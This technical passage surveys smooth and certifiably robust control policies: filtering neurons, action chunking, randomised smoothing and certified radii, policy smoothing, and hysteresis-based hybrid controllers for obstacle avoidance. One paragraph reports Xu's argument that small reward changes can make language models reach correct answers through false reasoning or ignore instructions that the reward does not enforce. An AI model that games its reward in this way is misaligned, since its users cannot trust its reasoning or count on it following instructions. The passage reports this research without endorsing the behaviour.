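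### SmODE: filtering neurons

Wang and colleagues put the filter into the neurons themselves. In continuous time, a first-order low-pass filter with input I and time constant τ obeys dx/dt = (I − x)/τ. In their network, SmODE, each neuron's state x follows a similar equation with two learned functions:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f\,(g-x).$$

The function f is the reciprocal of the time constant and is always positive. It depends on the signals from other neurons, so the filtering can be heavy in calm situations and light in urgent ones. The neuron moves towards the value g, which a tanh keeps between −1 and 1. If f and g stay fixed for one unit of time, the neuron keeps a fraction e^(−f) of its old distance from g, so an f of 0.22 corresponds to β = 0.8.

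If x and g both stay within ±M, the state cannot change faster than 2fM. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on f, which favours slow neurons, and a penalty on the square of the tanh's input, which keeps g close to zero. The second penalty also favours smaller actions, which are not necessarily smoother.

To compute an action, the program passes the observation through an ordinary network, solves the neurons' equations approximately in six iterations and applies a linear output layer with spectral normalisation. The neurons carry their states over from one action to the next, but start from zero at each policy update, so training adjusts the network without the memory it has when choosing actions.

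Wang and colleagues tested the network on a simulated car that had to change lanes twice, with Gaussian noise on its observations. The table lists the average change between successive actions and then the return. The liquid time-constant network is an earlier design whose neurons also have memory. Model predictive control (MPC) is a classical method that repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the car.

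| Controller | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| SmODE | 0.061 / −0.78 | 0.176 / −0.93 |
| LipsNet | 0.069 / −0.89 | 0.221 / −1.11 |
| Liquid time-constant network | 0.193 / −0.92 | 0.778 / −2.33 |
| MPC | 0.238 / −0.82 | 0.706 / −2.25 |
| Ordinary network | 0.312 / −1.11 | 0.964 / −3.09 |

At the higher noise level, SmODE cut action changes by 82% compared with the ordinary network. LipsNet, which has no filter, cut them by 77%, while the liquid network, which has memory but no smoothness penalties, cut them by only 19%. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to come from limiting sensitivity rather than from filtering. Engineers usually give an MPC controller estimates from a Kalman filter, so if this one received raw readings, its result is worse than it would be in practice.

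On eight other simulated tasks, each at two noise levels, SmODE had the smallest action changes in all 16 comparisons and the highest or tied for highest return in 14. The reductions were smaller than for the car. On Ant at the higher noise level, for example, the average change fell from 2.30 to 1.93. The size of some effects is uncertain because two of the paper's tables list identical returns for the Walker task but different action changes, 0.94 and 0.73. SmODE takes two to three times as long to train as an ordinary network.

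### Planning several actions at once

Action chunking changes how often the policy runs. The policy takes one observation and outputs a sequence of future actions, called a chunk. The robot carries out some or all of them before the policy runs again. Many robot foundation models (large networks trained on data from many tasks and often many robots) use action chunking.

New sensor noise can disturb the actions only at the boundary between two chunks. Suppose the sloped steering rule, with its gain of 2, takes a reading every ten steps and repeats that command in between. For a stationary car, the command still jumps five times a second, and each jump is as large as before, but the average change per step falls from 0.11 to 0.011, which makes the output look ten times as smooth.

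One remedy is to compute a new chunk at every step and average all the predictions for the current moment. With eight overlapping chunks and independent errors, this reduces the noise by a factor of √8, as a moving average over eight readings would. It causes less lag than a moving average because each older prediction was made for the present moment and already includes any movement the policy could predict. Only the response to unexpected changes is delayed. Averaging works poorly, however, when the chunks contain incompatible plans, such as passing an obstacle on opposite sides.

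Large models also take time to compute a chunk, and a robot that waits for them pauses between chunks. Real-time chunking starts computing the next chunk while the robot is carrying out the current one. For example, if the computation takes five steps, the robot carries out five more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method treats those five actions as fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to continue from them. This removes the pause and makes a jump between chunks less likely, but the new chunk still relies on an observation that is five steps old when the robot switches to it.

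### The cost in reaction time

A robot cannot react to an event until it makes its next observation and the policy computes new actions. If it carries out 25 actions per chunk at 50 actions a second and the computation takes 0.1 s, it takes 0.6 s to react to an obstacle that appears just after an observation. If the obstacle appears at a random moment, the delay averages 0.35 s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with these delays would cover 6 m before reacting in the worst case and 3.5 m on average.

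For the unstable system, the effect of reading the sensor less often can be calculated exactly. Suppose the controller reads the noisy sensor only once every H steps but otherwise plans perfectly. Just before each new reading, the variance of the deviation is 1.2^(2H) − 1 times the noise variance. This multiplier is the familiar 0.44 for H = 1, 5.2 for H = 5 and 37 for H = 10. Smoother plans don't reduce it, because the error from the last reading keeps growing until the next one.

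Chunks also make reinforcement learning harder. A robot with twelve motors and chunks of ten steps needs a policy with 120 outputs instead of 12. *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes Dual-Window Smoothing to get coherent action sequences without the extra outputs. The policy still outputs a single action, and a fixed rule then adjusts the actions over a short execution window so that they change smoothly.

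This creates a problem for the critic. Its usual training target is the next reward plus the estimated value of the following state, which assumes that the policy can choose freely again at the next step. During the execution window, the actions are already largely determined. The second window therefore extends the critic's target over the same horizon. With n steps in the window and discount factor γ, the natural form of such a target is

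$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}+\gamma^n\,Q(s_{t+n},a_{t+n}),$$

which counts the rewards that the whole sequence actually earned before relying on the critic's estimate. The method also adds a light penalty on differences between successive actions, like the temporal term in CAPS.

Dual-Window Smoothing outperformed the methods it was compared with in tests on the DeepMind Control Suite, energy management and camera-based driving, and it succeeded in every trial of a safety-critical overtaking task. Its reaction time depends on how strongly the fixed rule limits sudden changes of action. The overtaking success rate doesn't measure reaction time, but a test in which an obstacle appears in the middle of an execution window would.

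## Averaging over noise and guarantees for discrete choices

Filters and planned sequences work best when an action can take intermediate values. Many controllers instead choose from a short list, such as "push left" and "push right". A network like the critics described earlier estimates the value of each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Deep Q-networks (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method, work this way. The estimates change continuously with the input, but the choice switches abruptly when a different action's estimate becomes the highest.

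### The margin between the two best actions

Suppose the best action leads the runner-up by a margin m, and each value estimate has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. An input error of size d can lower the best action's estimate by at most Ld and raise any other estimate by at most Ld. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2Ld, and the choice stays the same if

$$m-2Ld>0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d<\frac{m}{2L}.$$

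With m = 0.6 and L = 3, no input error smaller than 0.1 can change the action. Halving all the estimates would not enlarge this radius, because it would halve both m and L.

The rule is sometimes too cautious. If an approaching obstacle lowers the values of all actions together, L is large but the lead hardly changes. If D bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two best estimates, the radius for that pair is m/D. In the example, D could be as high as 6, but a D of 2 would give a radius of 0.3.

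The guarantee is weakest near the decision boundary, where the controller is most likely to chatter. At the boundary, the two best estimates are equal, so the radius is zero. Elsewhere, the radius cannot exceed the distance to the boundary. For example, if a car is 2 cm from the lane's centre line, the radius is at most 2 cm, but the car's position sensor typically errs by 5 cm.

Training can widen the margin in most states, but near-ties remain. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained DQN agents with a penalty on small margins and recorded the smallest margin in 10,000 episodes of CartPole, the pole-balancing task. It was zero for agents trained without the penalty and at most about 0.0002 for those trained with it. Balancing the pole requires switching between left and right, and each switch crosses a point where the two actions tie.

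### Averaging the policy over artificial noise

Randomised smoothing makes a policy less sensitive without changing its network. The controller adds different random noise to many copies of each observation, runs the policy on each copy, and averages the resulting actions or takes a vote.

Averaging limits the steepness of any policy with bounded actions. Let the policy u produce actions between −1 and 1, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation s. The averaged action at x is

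$$\bar u(x)=\int u(t)\,p_x(t)\,dt,$$

where p_x is the bell curve centred on x. For two observations a distance d apart, only the centre of the curve differs. Since u never exceeds 1 in size,

$$|\bar u(x)-\bar u(x')|\le\int|p_x(t)-p_{x'}(t)|\,dt=2\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right)-1\right)\le\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac ds\approx\frac{0.8\,d}{s}.$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last step holds because the slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The averaged policy therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8/s, however steep the original policy is and however many inputs it has.

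The threshold steering rule reaches this limit. Averaged over noise, it becomes

$$\bar u(x)=2\,\Phi(x/s)-1,$$

which rises gradually from −1 to 1 and has a slope of exactly 0.8/s (to one decimal place) at the centre line. With s = 0.2 m, the slope there is 4 per metre, and a car 2 cm to the right gets a steering command of 0.08 instead of 1.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves a similar bound of 0.8 for functions between 0 and 1 with noise of standard deviation 1. Scaling that result to actions between −1 and 1 would give 1.6/s, twice the bound derived above.

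The noise level also limits useful responses. The braking controller described earlier needs a slope of 0.5 per metre. Because its action ranges only from 0 to 1, its slope can be at most 0.4/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in metres. The controller therefore can't reach the slope it needs if s is above 0.8 m.

The controller can only average a finite number of copies. Near the threshold, the average of N actions that are each −1 or 1 has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so a hundred copies would leave random variation of about 0.1, which itself causes jitter. Reusing the same noise values at every time step removes this variation, but the output then rises in small steps instead of smoothly.

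### Putting the choice to a vote

Averaging "push left" and "push right" is no use if the machine can do only one or the other. A vote instead selects the action that the policy chooses most often on the noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far the input can move before the winner can change. If the winner gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the winner stays the same for every input error shorter than

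$$R=\frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

This distance is the certified radius. With two actions, it simplifies to sΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two actions uses the worst case, which is the policy whose winning action loses vote share fastest as the input moves. Among all policies that give the winner a share p_A at x, this is the one with a straight decision boundary at right angles to the movement. After a movement of length d, the winner's share under that policy is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/s), which stays above one half as long as d is below sΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone, because the worst-case policy's winning action changes beyond it.

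For s = 0.05 m, a winner with 90% of the votes has a radius of 6.4 cm, and one with 60% has a radius of 1.3 cm. At 50% the radius is zero, so the vote has the same weakness at its decision boundary as the margin rule.

Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier reproduces the same classifier, so the vote doesn't move a straight boundary. The steering threshold is a one-dimensional example. At 2 cm to the right of the line, 66% of the noisy copies vote for steering left, so the action is the same as before, and the certified radius is exactly 2 cm. Because the threshold stays where it was, the vote doesn't reduce chattering there.

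Voting removes small irregularities in a learned policy. Suppose the network wrongly chooses the opposite action in a strip 1 cm wide, far from the centre line. With s = 0.05 m, only about 8% of the copies land in the strip even when the car is in the middle of it, so the strip doesn't change the result of the vote. Voting should therefore reduce jitter caused by ragged decision regions, but it will not reduce jitter at a clean threshold.

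More noise allows larger certified radii but hides details that the policy needs. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 gave an ordinary accuracy of 67%. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the classifier could certify some images to a radius of 3, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

The true vote shares are unknown, so the program estimates them from samples and uses conservative confidence bounds in the formula. Suppose every copy votes for the same action and the program accepts a 0.1% risk of error. With 100 copies, the lower bound on the true share is 93%, which gives a radius of 1.5s. With 10,000 copies, the radius is 3.2s, so a hundred times the computation roughly doubles the radius. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, reports that this worst-case analysis has performed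 better than certificates based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence.

### Guarantees for each decision

In reinforcement learning, one changed action can alter everything that follows. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced a model of this risk, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, along with the penalty described earlier. It adds an adversary to the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The adversary replaces each observation with one from a permitted set around the true state. The policy acts on the false observation, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state. For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the sign of the reward reversed.

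*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Lütjens, Everett and How, uses lower bounds to choose an action instead of certifying the usual one. For each action, the controller calculates a lower bound on the estimated value over all the states that could have produced the sensor reading, then takes the action with the highest bound. For example, it would prefer an action with an estimated value of 8 and a lower bound of 7 to one with an estimated value of 10 and a lower bound of 2. The guarantee applies to the network's estimates, which may be wrong.

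Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, smooth the value estimates by averaging each one over noisy copies of the observation. After rescaling the averages Q̄ to lie between 0 and 1, they obtain a radius for each decision:

$$r=\frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar Q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar Q_2)\right),$$

where Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ belong to the best action and the runner-up. If these are 0.6 and 0.4 with s = 0.1, the radius is 0.025. Doubling s would not help if the extra noise narrowed the values to 0.55 and 0.45, since the radius would still be 0.025.

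The best noise level therefore depends on the task. In the video game Freeway, Wu, Li and colleagues could use noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, and the larger levels greatly improved the guarantees for agents trained to be robust. In Pong, a level between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the agents. The radius in Pong also rose and fell periodically during play.

### From single decisions to whole episodes

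If every action in an episode has a radius larger than the observation errors, and the system itself is deterministic, the return cannot change. But the radius condition is hard to meet over many steps. If each of 200 decisions independently had a 99% chance of meeting it, all of them would meet it in only 13% of episodes.

When some decisions don't qualify, *CROP* can search through the alternatives. At each step it lists the actions that an error of the permitted size might cause and follows each one in the simulator. The lowest return at the end of any branch is an absolute lower bound, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The search requires a deterministic simulator, and the number of branches grows quickly. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce about a million.

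*CROP*'s other method treats the whole sequence of observation errors as one long input. If each of H errors has length at most ε, the sequence has length at most ε√H, which equals s when H = 100 and ε = 0.1s. The median return under attack is then at least the 16th percentile of the returns with smoothing noise alone. A bound on the mean is much looser. If returns range from 0 to 200, the same errors could lower the guaranteed mean by 160 under the Lipschitz constant that Wu, Li and colleagues use, or by 80 under the sharper constant derived above.

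Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return of the whole episode directly, so individual actions are free to change. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on that single noisy copy. Suppose it reaches some target return with probability p when nobody interferes. If an adversary then adds errors δ₁, δ₂, … to the observations, the probability is still at least

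$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac Bs\right), \qquad B\ge\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2+\|\delta_2\|^2+\cdots}.$$

With p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 74% for B = s and 36% for B = 2s.

This resembles Cohen and colleagues' formula, but their proof doesn't cover it. An adversary can choose each error after seeing how the agent reacted to earlier noise, so the errors are no longer one fixed shift of a bell curve. Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by acting randomly. They then show that replacing its last two errors with a single error of the same combined length leaves the worst-case probability unchanged. Repeating the replacement moves the whole budget B into one component of the first observation, where the ordinary formula applies.

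To bound the mean return, they apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible return and add up the results. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes an optimisation method that bounds the mean directly.

### Certified and measured returns

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole, Freeway, Mountain Car, and a one-point version of Pong. On CartPole and Pong, the smoothed agents' certified return against any attack within the budget was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certified return. The guarantees may be loose, or the attack may have been weak because an attacker cannot know in advance which noise the agent will add.

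The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player scores 21 points. The formula accounts for the possibility that an early error damages all later rewards, but an error in one rally of Pong hardly affects the next. The budget an attacker needs to damage every rally grows with the square root of the number of rallies, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

In 2025, Wang, Moore and colleagues improved the trade-off by training agents specifically for policy smoothing. Their method, CAMP, penalises the network when the best action's lead over the next best is small. Adding this penalty to ordinary value learning made the network overestimate values, so they train one network to learn values in the usual way and a second to copy its choices while widening the lead.

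CAMP raised the certified return on all five tasks tested and doubled it in one version of CartPole, though gains on the video games were smaller. In a simulated driving task, attacks with a budget of at least 0.4 sharply reduced the returns of agents trained only with added noise, but did not affect CAMP agents trained with noise. In noise-free training, CAMP barely changed the return (195.8 against 199.5 in the worst case). Certified returns under policy smoothing are still generally well below what the same agent earns without noise, and they fall quickly towards zero as the attack budget grows.

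### One noisy copy makes jitter worse

Despite its name, policy smoothing gives a guarantee about the distribution of returns rather than the smoothness of actions, and the noise the agent adds makes each action less predictable. The table shows the average change between successive actions under each method for the threshold steering rule, with the same sensor errors of 0.05 m and a stationary car. The values are calculated assuming enough copies for an exact average or vote.

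| Use of each reading | Car 0.02 m from the line | Car 0.10 m from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule alone | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Vote over noisy copies | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Average over copies, s = 0.05 m | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Average over copies, s = 0.2 m | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| One noisy copy, s = 0.05 m | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| One noisy copy, s = 0.2 m | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Only averaging reduces jitter near the line. Acting on one noisy copy increases jitter at both distances, and at 0.10 m even the smaller noise level triples it. An engineer who wants both the guarantee and gentle motor commands would need another way to smooth the output.

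### Computing cost and the limits of a radius

Averaging and voting require a lot of computation while the controller is running. At 50 actions a second, 100 copies per action require 5,000 network evaluations a second, although a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. Policy smoothing needs only one evaluation per action, so most of its extra computation happens before the controller is used. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate. At their reported speeds, that takes about half an hour for CartPole and up to 13 hours for full-length Pong if the episodes run one after another. CAMP also roughly doubled training time on five of its six task versions.

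A certified radius covers only errors up to a stated size. If the radius is 0.1 m and the sensor errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, about 4.6% of readings fall outside it. At 50 readings a second, that happens more than twice a second. No finite radius covers every Gaussian error, so an engineer has to show separately that larger errors are rare enough. A miscalibrated camera or an unfamiliar road can also change the observation by far more than the radius.

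The guarantee covers even the most damaging errors within the permitted size, so it is pessimistic about ordinary noise. CartPole has four inputs and lasts up to 200 steps, so independent sensor errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 have a total length of about 0.28. If s = 0.2 and the agent normally succeeds in 95% of episodes, the formula guarantees success in only 59%. But the agent already acts under noise 20 times as large, and the sensor errors increase the total noise by about 0.1%, so they would hardly affect its success rate.

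Like a low smoothness score, a large radius also doesn't show that the action is right.

### Near-ties and random choice

Ties between actions can also make the result of training unstable. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses how a language model's optimal policy depends on the reward used in training. If the reward changes by at most c, the optimal action values change by at most c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, but the best action can change abruptly. For example, if two answers are worth 1.000 and 0.999, lowering the reward for the first by 0.002 makes the second optimal. Xu argues that such flips help explain why language models sometimes reach correct answers through false reasoning or ignore instructions that the reward doesn't enforce. This problem differs from sensitivity to inputs, where the policy stays fixed and only the observation changes. A policy whose outputs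 vary smoothly with its inputs could still be replaced by a very different one after retraining with a slightly different reward. Much of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' findings, and the argument concerns exactly optimal policies, which practical training may not reach.

Xu proves that rewarding randomness in the policy, known as entropy regularisation, restores continuity. Near a tie, the policy then divides its probability between the two actions and shifts it gradually as their values change. Controllers can do the same with respect to their inputs. If one action leads the other by Δ, a common rule chooses it with probability

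$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}},$$

where a larger τ means more randomness.

The probability changes gradually, but each executed action is still either left or right. Suppose the value of steering left minus the value of steering right is 6 times the car's offset in metres, and τ = 0.5. At 2 cm to the right of the line, the controller steers left with probability 0.56, and the average command is only 0.12. But if it draws a new action at each step, two successive actions differ with probability 2 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.49. At 50 steps a second, the steering reverses about 25 times a second even with a perfect sensor, whereas a controller that always took the better action would not reverse at all.

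Reducing τ makes reversals rarer away from the line, but at an exact tie the probability of a reversal is one half for any τ. If intermediate actions are possible, the controller can output the average command of 0.12 instead of drawing at random. Otherwise, it has to keep one choice for more than one step.

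## Choosing between incompatible actions with hysteresis

A controller needs memory to keep a choice for more than one step. Most of the policies described so far are memoryless, meaning the action depends only on the current observation. When a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, a memoryless policy has a problem that neither smoothing nor a sharper switch can solve.

### Why some start always fails

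Suppose a vehicle drives forward at 1 m/s and its policy sets a sideways speed between −1 m/s (right) and 1 m/s (left). An obstacle 1 m ahead extends 0.25 m to each side of the centre line. A vehicle that starts more than 0.75 m left of the line can pass only on the left, because it cannot move far enough sideways in one second to pass on the right. The reverse holds for a vehicle that starts more than 0.75 m right of the line.

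Suppose also that the policy is continuous with a finite Lipschitz constant, so that vehicles with nearly equal starts follow nearly equal paths. Some start must then lead to a crash:

1. A vehicle that passes on the left clears the obstacle by some margin, so vehicles that start close enough to it also pass on the left. The starts that pass left therefore form an open set, and so do the starts that pass right.
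2. Neither set is empty, and no start belongs to both.
3. Move along the starting line from right to left, and let c be the first point at which vehicles stop passing on the right. The vehicle from c can't pass on the right, because then vehicles that start slightly further left would too. It can't pass on the left either, because then vehicles that start slightly further right would do the same. It therefore hits the obstacle.

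Blending two good actions can produce a bad one. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering full left or full right avoids it, but a continuous policy that changes from one to the other must pass through steering straight, which leads to a collision. A fuzzy controller that averages the two rules also steers straight into the obstacle.

Smoothing the policy widens the band of starting positions that lead to a crash. If K is the policy's Lipschitz constant, two vehicles side by side move apart at a speed of at most K times the distance between them, so in one second that distance grows by a factor of at most e^K. The two paths that just graze the sides of the obstacle are 0.5 m apart when they reach it, so they must have started at least 0.5e^(−K) m apart. Every vehicle that started between them crashes. This band is at least 18 cm wide for K = 1 per second, 3.4 mm for K = 5, and about 0.02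 mm for K = 10.

The proof requires starting positions on both sides of the line from which only one steering direction avoids a crash. If every start were within 0.75 m of the line, "always steer left" would be a continuous policy that never crashes. A fixed convention like this is the simplest remedy where the task allows one.

A convention doesn't help if the vehicle has to reach a target from anywhere around the obstacle, even if it can move in any direction. If a ring of vehicles around the obstacle all followed the same continuous policy, and all reached the target and stayed there, the ring would shrink to a point without breaking. That can't happen unless some vehicle crosses the obstacle. Montgomery and Sanfelice generalize this argument in *Hybrid Control, Morse Theory and Ivan Kupka*. The motion towards a stable target contracts the set of starting positions that lead to it to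 a point, so that set can't have a hole in it.

A vehicle that can stop usually fails by stalling rather than crashing. Wang and Tayebi (2024), in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance*, note that under continuous feedback each round obstacle creates at least one saddle point, an equilibrium away from the target. The vehicle still reaches the target from almost every starting point, but continuous feedback cannot make it do so from all of them. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* (2024) reports the same limitation for navigation methods that combine a function for reaching the target with a barrier function for safety.

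A system that starts close to a stalling point also takes longer to reach its target. Montgomery and Sanfelice consider an object that has to turn to face a given direction. If θ is its angle from that direction and it turns at the rate −sin θ, it reaches the target from every angle except θ = π, where it faces exactly the opposite way and stays still. If it starts 0.01 radians from this stalling point, it needs 5.3 seconds to get a quarter turn away from it, and if it starts 0.0001 radians away, it needs 9.9 seconds. At full speed, a quarter turn takes 1.6 seconds.

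### Small errors can defeat a sharp switch

If the sensor is perfect, a discontinuous policy avoids the crash by steering full left whenever the vehicle is on or left of the line, and full right otherwise. But suppose the sensor reports a vehicle slightly left of the line as slightly right of it, and one slightly right as slightly left. Each wrong reading makes the vehicle steer back towards the line, so it drives into the obstacle.

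In 2006, Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues, in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, proved that this can happen to any memoryless rule, continuous or not, under the following assumptions:

- The vehicle and its policy together obey dx/dt = f(x), where f may jump but stays bounded near every point.
- At least one path exists from every start, and no path ends after a finite time.
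- Two or more sets cover the region in question, such as the starts that pass left and the starts that pass right. Arbitrarily close to every point of the boundary between them, there are starts whose paths remain in different sets for some time.

For any error size ε, however small, and any start within ε of the boundary, there is a sequence of measurement errors, each smaller than ε, that can keep the vehicle within ε of the boundary for as long as it remains in the region. In the obstacle problem, that can be long enough to make a crash unavoidable.

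This is easiest to see when noise-free paths never change sides. A constant error can place the reported position on the opposite side of the boundary from the real one. The reported position then follows a noise-free path, so it stays on its side. As long as the real position stays on the other side, the boundary lies between the two, so the vehicle is less than ε from it. If the vehicle reaches the boundary, a new error can be chosen in the same way. Earlier proofs of this result used more advanced mathematics.

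The theorem proves that harmful errors exist, but not that they are likely. With independent random errors, the vehicle usually escapes because the policy steers it away from the boundary, whereas in the lane-keeping example the policy steers it towards the boundary. If the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 cm and the controller takes 50 readings a second, a vehicle starting exactly on the line takes about 0.31 seconds on average to move 0.25 m to one side, compared with 0.26 seconds with a perfect sensor. The danger comes from an attacker, or from errors that happen to depend on the vehicle's position.

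Holding each action for a short time also gives some protection. At 50 decisions a second and full sideways speed, the vehicle moves 2 cm between decisions, so errors below 1 cm cannot keep it at the line. Sanfelice and colleagues say earlier sample-and-hold controllers are robust in this way. The theorem doesn't cover these controllers because holding an action requires memory.

### Switching with a memory

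Hysteresis is a rule that keeps the current choice until the input has moved clearly past the boundary. For example, a thermostat with hysteresis might switch the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. At 20 °C, the heating stays on if it was already on and off if it was already off. A hybrid controller combines continuous motion with stored, discrete choices like this one.

Sanfelice and colleagues illustrate their version with a robot arm that has to carry an object to either of two destinations, 1 unit left and 1 unit right of the origin. For each destination i, a function V_i measures the squared distance to it. A memoryless rule would head for the nearer destination, and small errors could keep the arm near the midline. The hybrid controller stores its current destination q and compares it with the alternative q′:

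$$\text{may switch if } V_q \ge 1.3\,V_{q'}, \qquad \text{must switch if } V_q > 2\,V_{q'}.$$

On the straight line between the destinations, an arm heading for the left one may switch to the right one once it is 0.066 units right of the midpoint, and must switch beyond 0.17 units. Between those distances it may do either, so the controller still has a permitted move when a reading is slightly wrong. Sanfelice and colleagues prove that the arm still gets close to a destination if the errors are small enough.

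They put the tolerable error at about 0.12, roughly the distance between the switching points for the two directions. They reason that after one switch, an error must carry the reading across that whole gap to cause another. But an arm at the midpoint is only 0.066 from either switching point, so alternating errors slightly larger than that can keep reversing the choice. If errors can go in either direction, the gap must be more than twice the largest error to rule out repeated switching.

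For obstacle avoidance, Sanfelice and colleagues define two overlapping regions, one for passing above the obstacle and one for passing below. In each region, the controller descends a separate function that has no saddle point there. In one simulation, errors of 0.08 pushed the vehicle towards the edge of the region for its chosen route. The controller switched once, and the vehicle reached the target by the other route. With a single function for the whole plane, certain errors had trapped the vehicle at the saddle point.

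Montgomery and Sanfelice use one stored bit for the turning problem. When the bit is 0, the object turns at the rate −sin θ. Near the stalling point, the bit changes to 1, and the object turns in a fixed direction until it is well away from that point. They extend this construction to all compact connected manifolds, a class of curved spaces that includes spheres.

Hysteresis also reduces chattering in the earlier steering example, but a sloped rule is better when moderate actions work, as they do there. Suppose the threshold rule changes direction only when a reading is more than 10 cm past the centre line. For a stationary car 2 cm off the line, with the same sensor errors as before, reversals drop from about 23 a second to 0.7. But a moving car would keep steering at full strength until it appeared to be 10 cm past the line, then do the same in the other direction, and so weave down the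 lane.

### Training a policy for each choice

Hand-designed hybrid controllers require an engineer to know the alternative actions and write a rule for each. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) present HyRL, which finds the alternatives from the behaviour of an ordinary learned policy. It looks for critical points, which are states around which the policy sends nearby starting states in opposite directions.

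Their first example is a point that has to move around a circle to angle 0, at a speed of up to 1 radian per second in either direction. The reward is the negative of the distance from the target, so the two directions are equally good from the opposite point, at angle π. HyRL has seven steps:

1. Train a policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, here PPO.
2. Find its critical points. On the circle, there is one at π.
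3. Split the states into two regions that meet at the critical points. The clockwise region runs from 0 to π and the anticlockwise region from π to 2π.
4. Take the part of the trained policy that belongs to each region.
5. Extend each region by running its part of the policy backwards in time from near the critical points. After half a second of backward motion, the clockwise region reaches 1.13π and the anticlockwise region begins at 0.87π.
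6. Train a separate policy on each extended region, starting from the original one.
7. Store which policy is active, and switch only when the reading leaves that policy's extended region.

In the overlap from 0.87π to 1.13π, either policy may be active. Once the clockwise policy is active, it keeps moving the point clockwise through the overlap, so a small error near π no longer changes the direction.

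Neither new policy has to reverse direction within its own region. de Priester and colleagues argue that step 6 therefore needs no more computation than the original training, because a continuous network no longer has to approximate a jump. Having separate policies should also make smoothing safer, since a penalty on each one would not blend the two directions.

The second example is a vehicle with the same dynamics as the one at the start of this section. Its DQN policy chooses among five sideways speeds and must steer past an obstacle to reach a target 3 units ahead.

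| | Circle | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | PPO | DQN |
| Size of measurement error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Original policy, central start | stalled near the critical point | hit the obstacle |
| HyRL, central start | reached the target | reached the target |
| Width of the overlap | 0.26π, or about 0.82 | at least 0.11 |

In each example, the researchers ran HyRL from each of five starting points, once with each policy active at first. When the starting point was inside the overlap, the direction depended on which policy was active at first, as intended. The original and hysteresis controllers received the same error signal.

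These are two small simulations, with one and two state variables. The paper doesn't give success rates over repeated training runs. It gives the size of the errors but not how they were generated, which matters because random errors would usually let the original policies escape. The comparison also leaves out ordinary policies with memory, which might have learned to keep a choice without an added switching rule.

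### What hysteresis costs

According to de Priester and colleagues, the overlap has to be wider than the expected error. The calculation for the robot arm suggests that it has to be twice as wide as that error if errors can occur in either direction. The circle example easily meets this stricter condition, since its overlap is 0.82 and the condition requires 0.2. In the obstacle example, the overlap is only known to be at least 0.11, so the successful runs don't rule out a crash under less favourable errors of the same size.

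With a wider overlap, the controller can keep a choice for longer after it has stopped being the best. If the point on the circle is just inside 1.13π and the clockwise policy is active, the point travels 1.13π to the target instead of 0.87π, which is 30% further. Near an obstacle, the overlap also has to end early enough for the vehicle to get around under the other policy. Noisy sensors require a wide overlap, but a nearby obstacle leaves little room for one, so some combinations of noise and distance have no safe setting.

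Critical points are harder to find in realistic tasks. De Priester and colleagues found them automatically in both examples, where the reward was symmetric and the state could be drawn on a page. If a search checks 100 values of each state variable, two variables need 10,000 checks and six need a trillion. If the search misses a critical point, that point gets no overlap and the original weakness remains there. When the observation is a camera image, it is also unclear how to run the policy backwards in time.

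The action can still jump when the choice switches. Wang and Tayebi propose a mechanism that keeps the command continuous while the stored choice changes instantly. The command may then pass through "straight ahead", but only briefly, because hysteresis prevents the choice from flipping back and forth.

### From one obstacle to many

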